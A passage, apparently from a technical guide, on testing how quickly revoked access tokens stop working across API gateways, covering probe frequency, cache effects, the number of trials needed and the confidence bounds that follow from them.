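The machines that make the calls need synchronised clocks. Liu and colleagues kept their machines' clocks within ten milliseconds of one another. An operator measuring a lag of a minute or more can accept larger errors, but if a test machine's clock is five seconds slow, the measured lag will be five seconds too short.

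For a tool that makes changes, the test call can write a row to a test table. The operator should then check the table for the row, since a tool may report a timeout after writing it.

Logs are weaker evidence of revocation than test calls, because a thief may only have paused when a log shows no accepted calls from a stolen token. Logged refusals can also be hard to interpret. Leon found that Google's console groups rejected requests from all deleted keys under one "UNKNOWN" label, so an operator cannot tell which deleted key someone is trying to use.

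### How often to probe

Suppose a gateway runs on one server, and the test calls are *d* seconds apart. If the last accepted call comes *t* seconds after the revocation, access ended at some point between

*t* and *t* + *d*

With ten seconds between calls, the true lag could be almost ten seconds longer than the measured one, enough for the agent in the running example to make another 200 calls.

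If a gateway runs on many servers, infrequent calls can also miss the slow ones. Say 1% of the servers accept the token for a minute longer than the rest, and each call goes to a server at random. The probability that every test call in that minute misses the slow servers is

0.99^(60/*d*)

| Time between test calls | Agent calls in that time | Chance of missing the slow 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 200 | 94% |
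| 1 s | 20 | 55% |
| 0.25 s | 5 | 9% |
| 0.05 s | 1 | Under 0.001% |

The last row matches the compromised agent's call rate. Testing eight gateways from two regions at that rate takes 320 calls a second, a modest load for a system whose 10,000 agents might each make one call a second. If an operator has to test more slowly, the true lag may be longer than measured.

Infrequent test calls can also hide the effect of a cache. If a gateway caches each decision for ten seconds, a test call every 30 seconds always triggers a new lookup, but a busy agent could still get access through a decision cached just before the revocation.

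### How many trials to run

Suppose an operator runs ten trials and the token stops working within 95 seconds in all of them. That does not rule out longer lags. If a fraction *p* of revocations take longer than 95 seconds, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets this equal to 0.05 to find the largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

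(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For ten trials, *p* is 26%, so about one revocation in four could still take longer than 95 seconds. For more than 30 trials, *p* is close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

The longest lag seen in a short test is also likely to be below the true maximum. In the running example, the design allows a lag of up to 95 seconds, but only about 1.6% of revocations take longer than 90 seconds. The table shows how likely an operator is to see at least one revocation that takes longer than 90 seconds.

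| Trials | Largest plausible share of lags over the limit, if none exceeded it | Chance of seeing a lag over 90 s in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 38% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 80% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99% |

If conditions stay the same, the next revocation after ten trials has a 1 in 11 chance of taking longer than all of them, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the slowest. An automated test that runs every hour produces 720 trials in a 30-day month. If none of them exceeds the limit, the largest plausible share of revocations that would exceed it falls to about 0.4%.

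These figures hold only if the trials are independent and conditions resemble those of a real incident. A hundred trials on one quiet afternoon are weak evidence of how revocation will perform when the issuer is overloaded or a gateway has lost its connection.

The operator can simulate a lost connection by blocking a spare gateway's list downloads, much as Liu and colleagues blocked receiver B's messages. With the 180-second age limit, the gateway should stop accepting calls within 215 seconds of the revocation. The operator should also check that the failed downloads set off an alarm.
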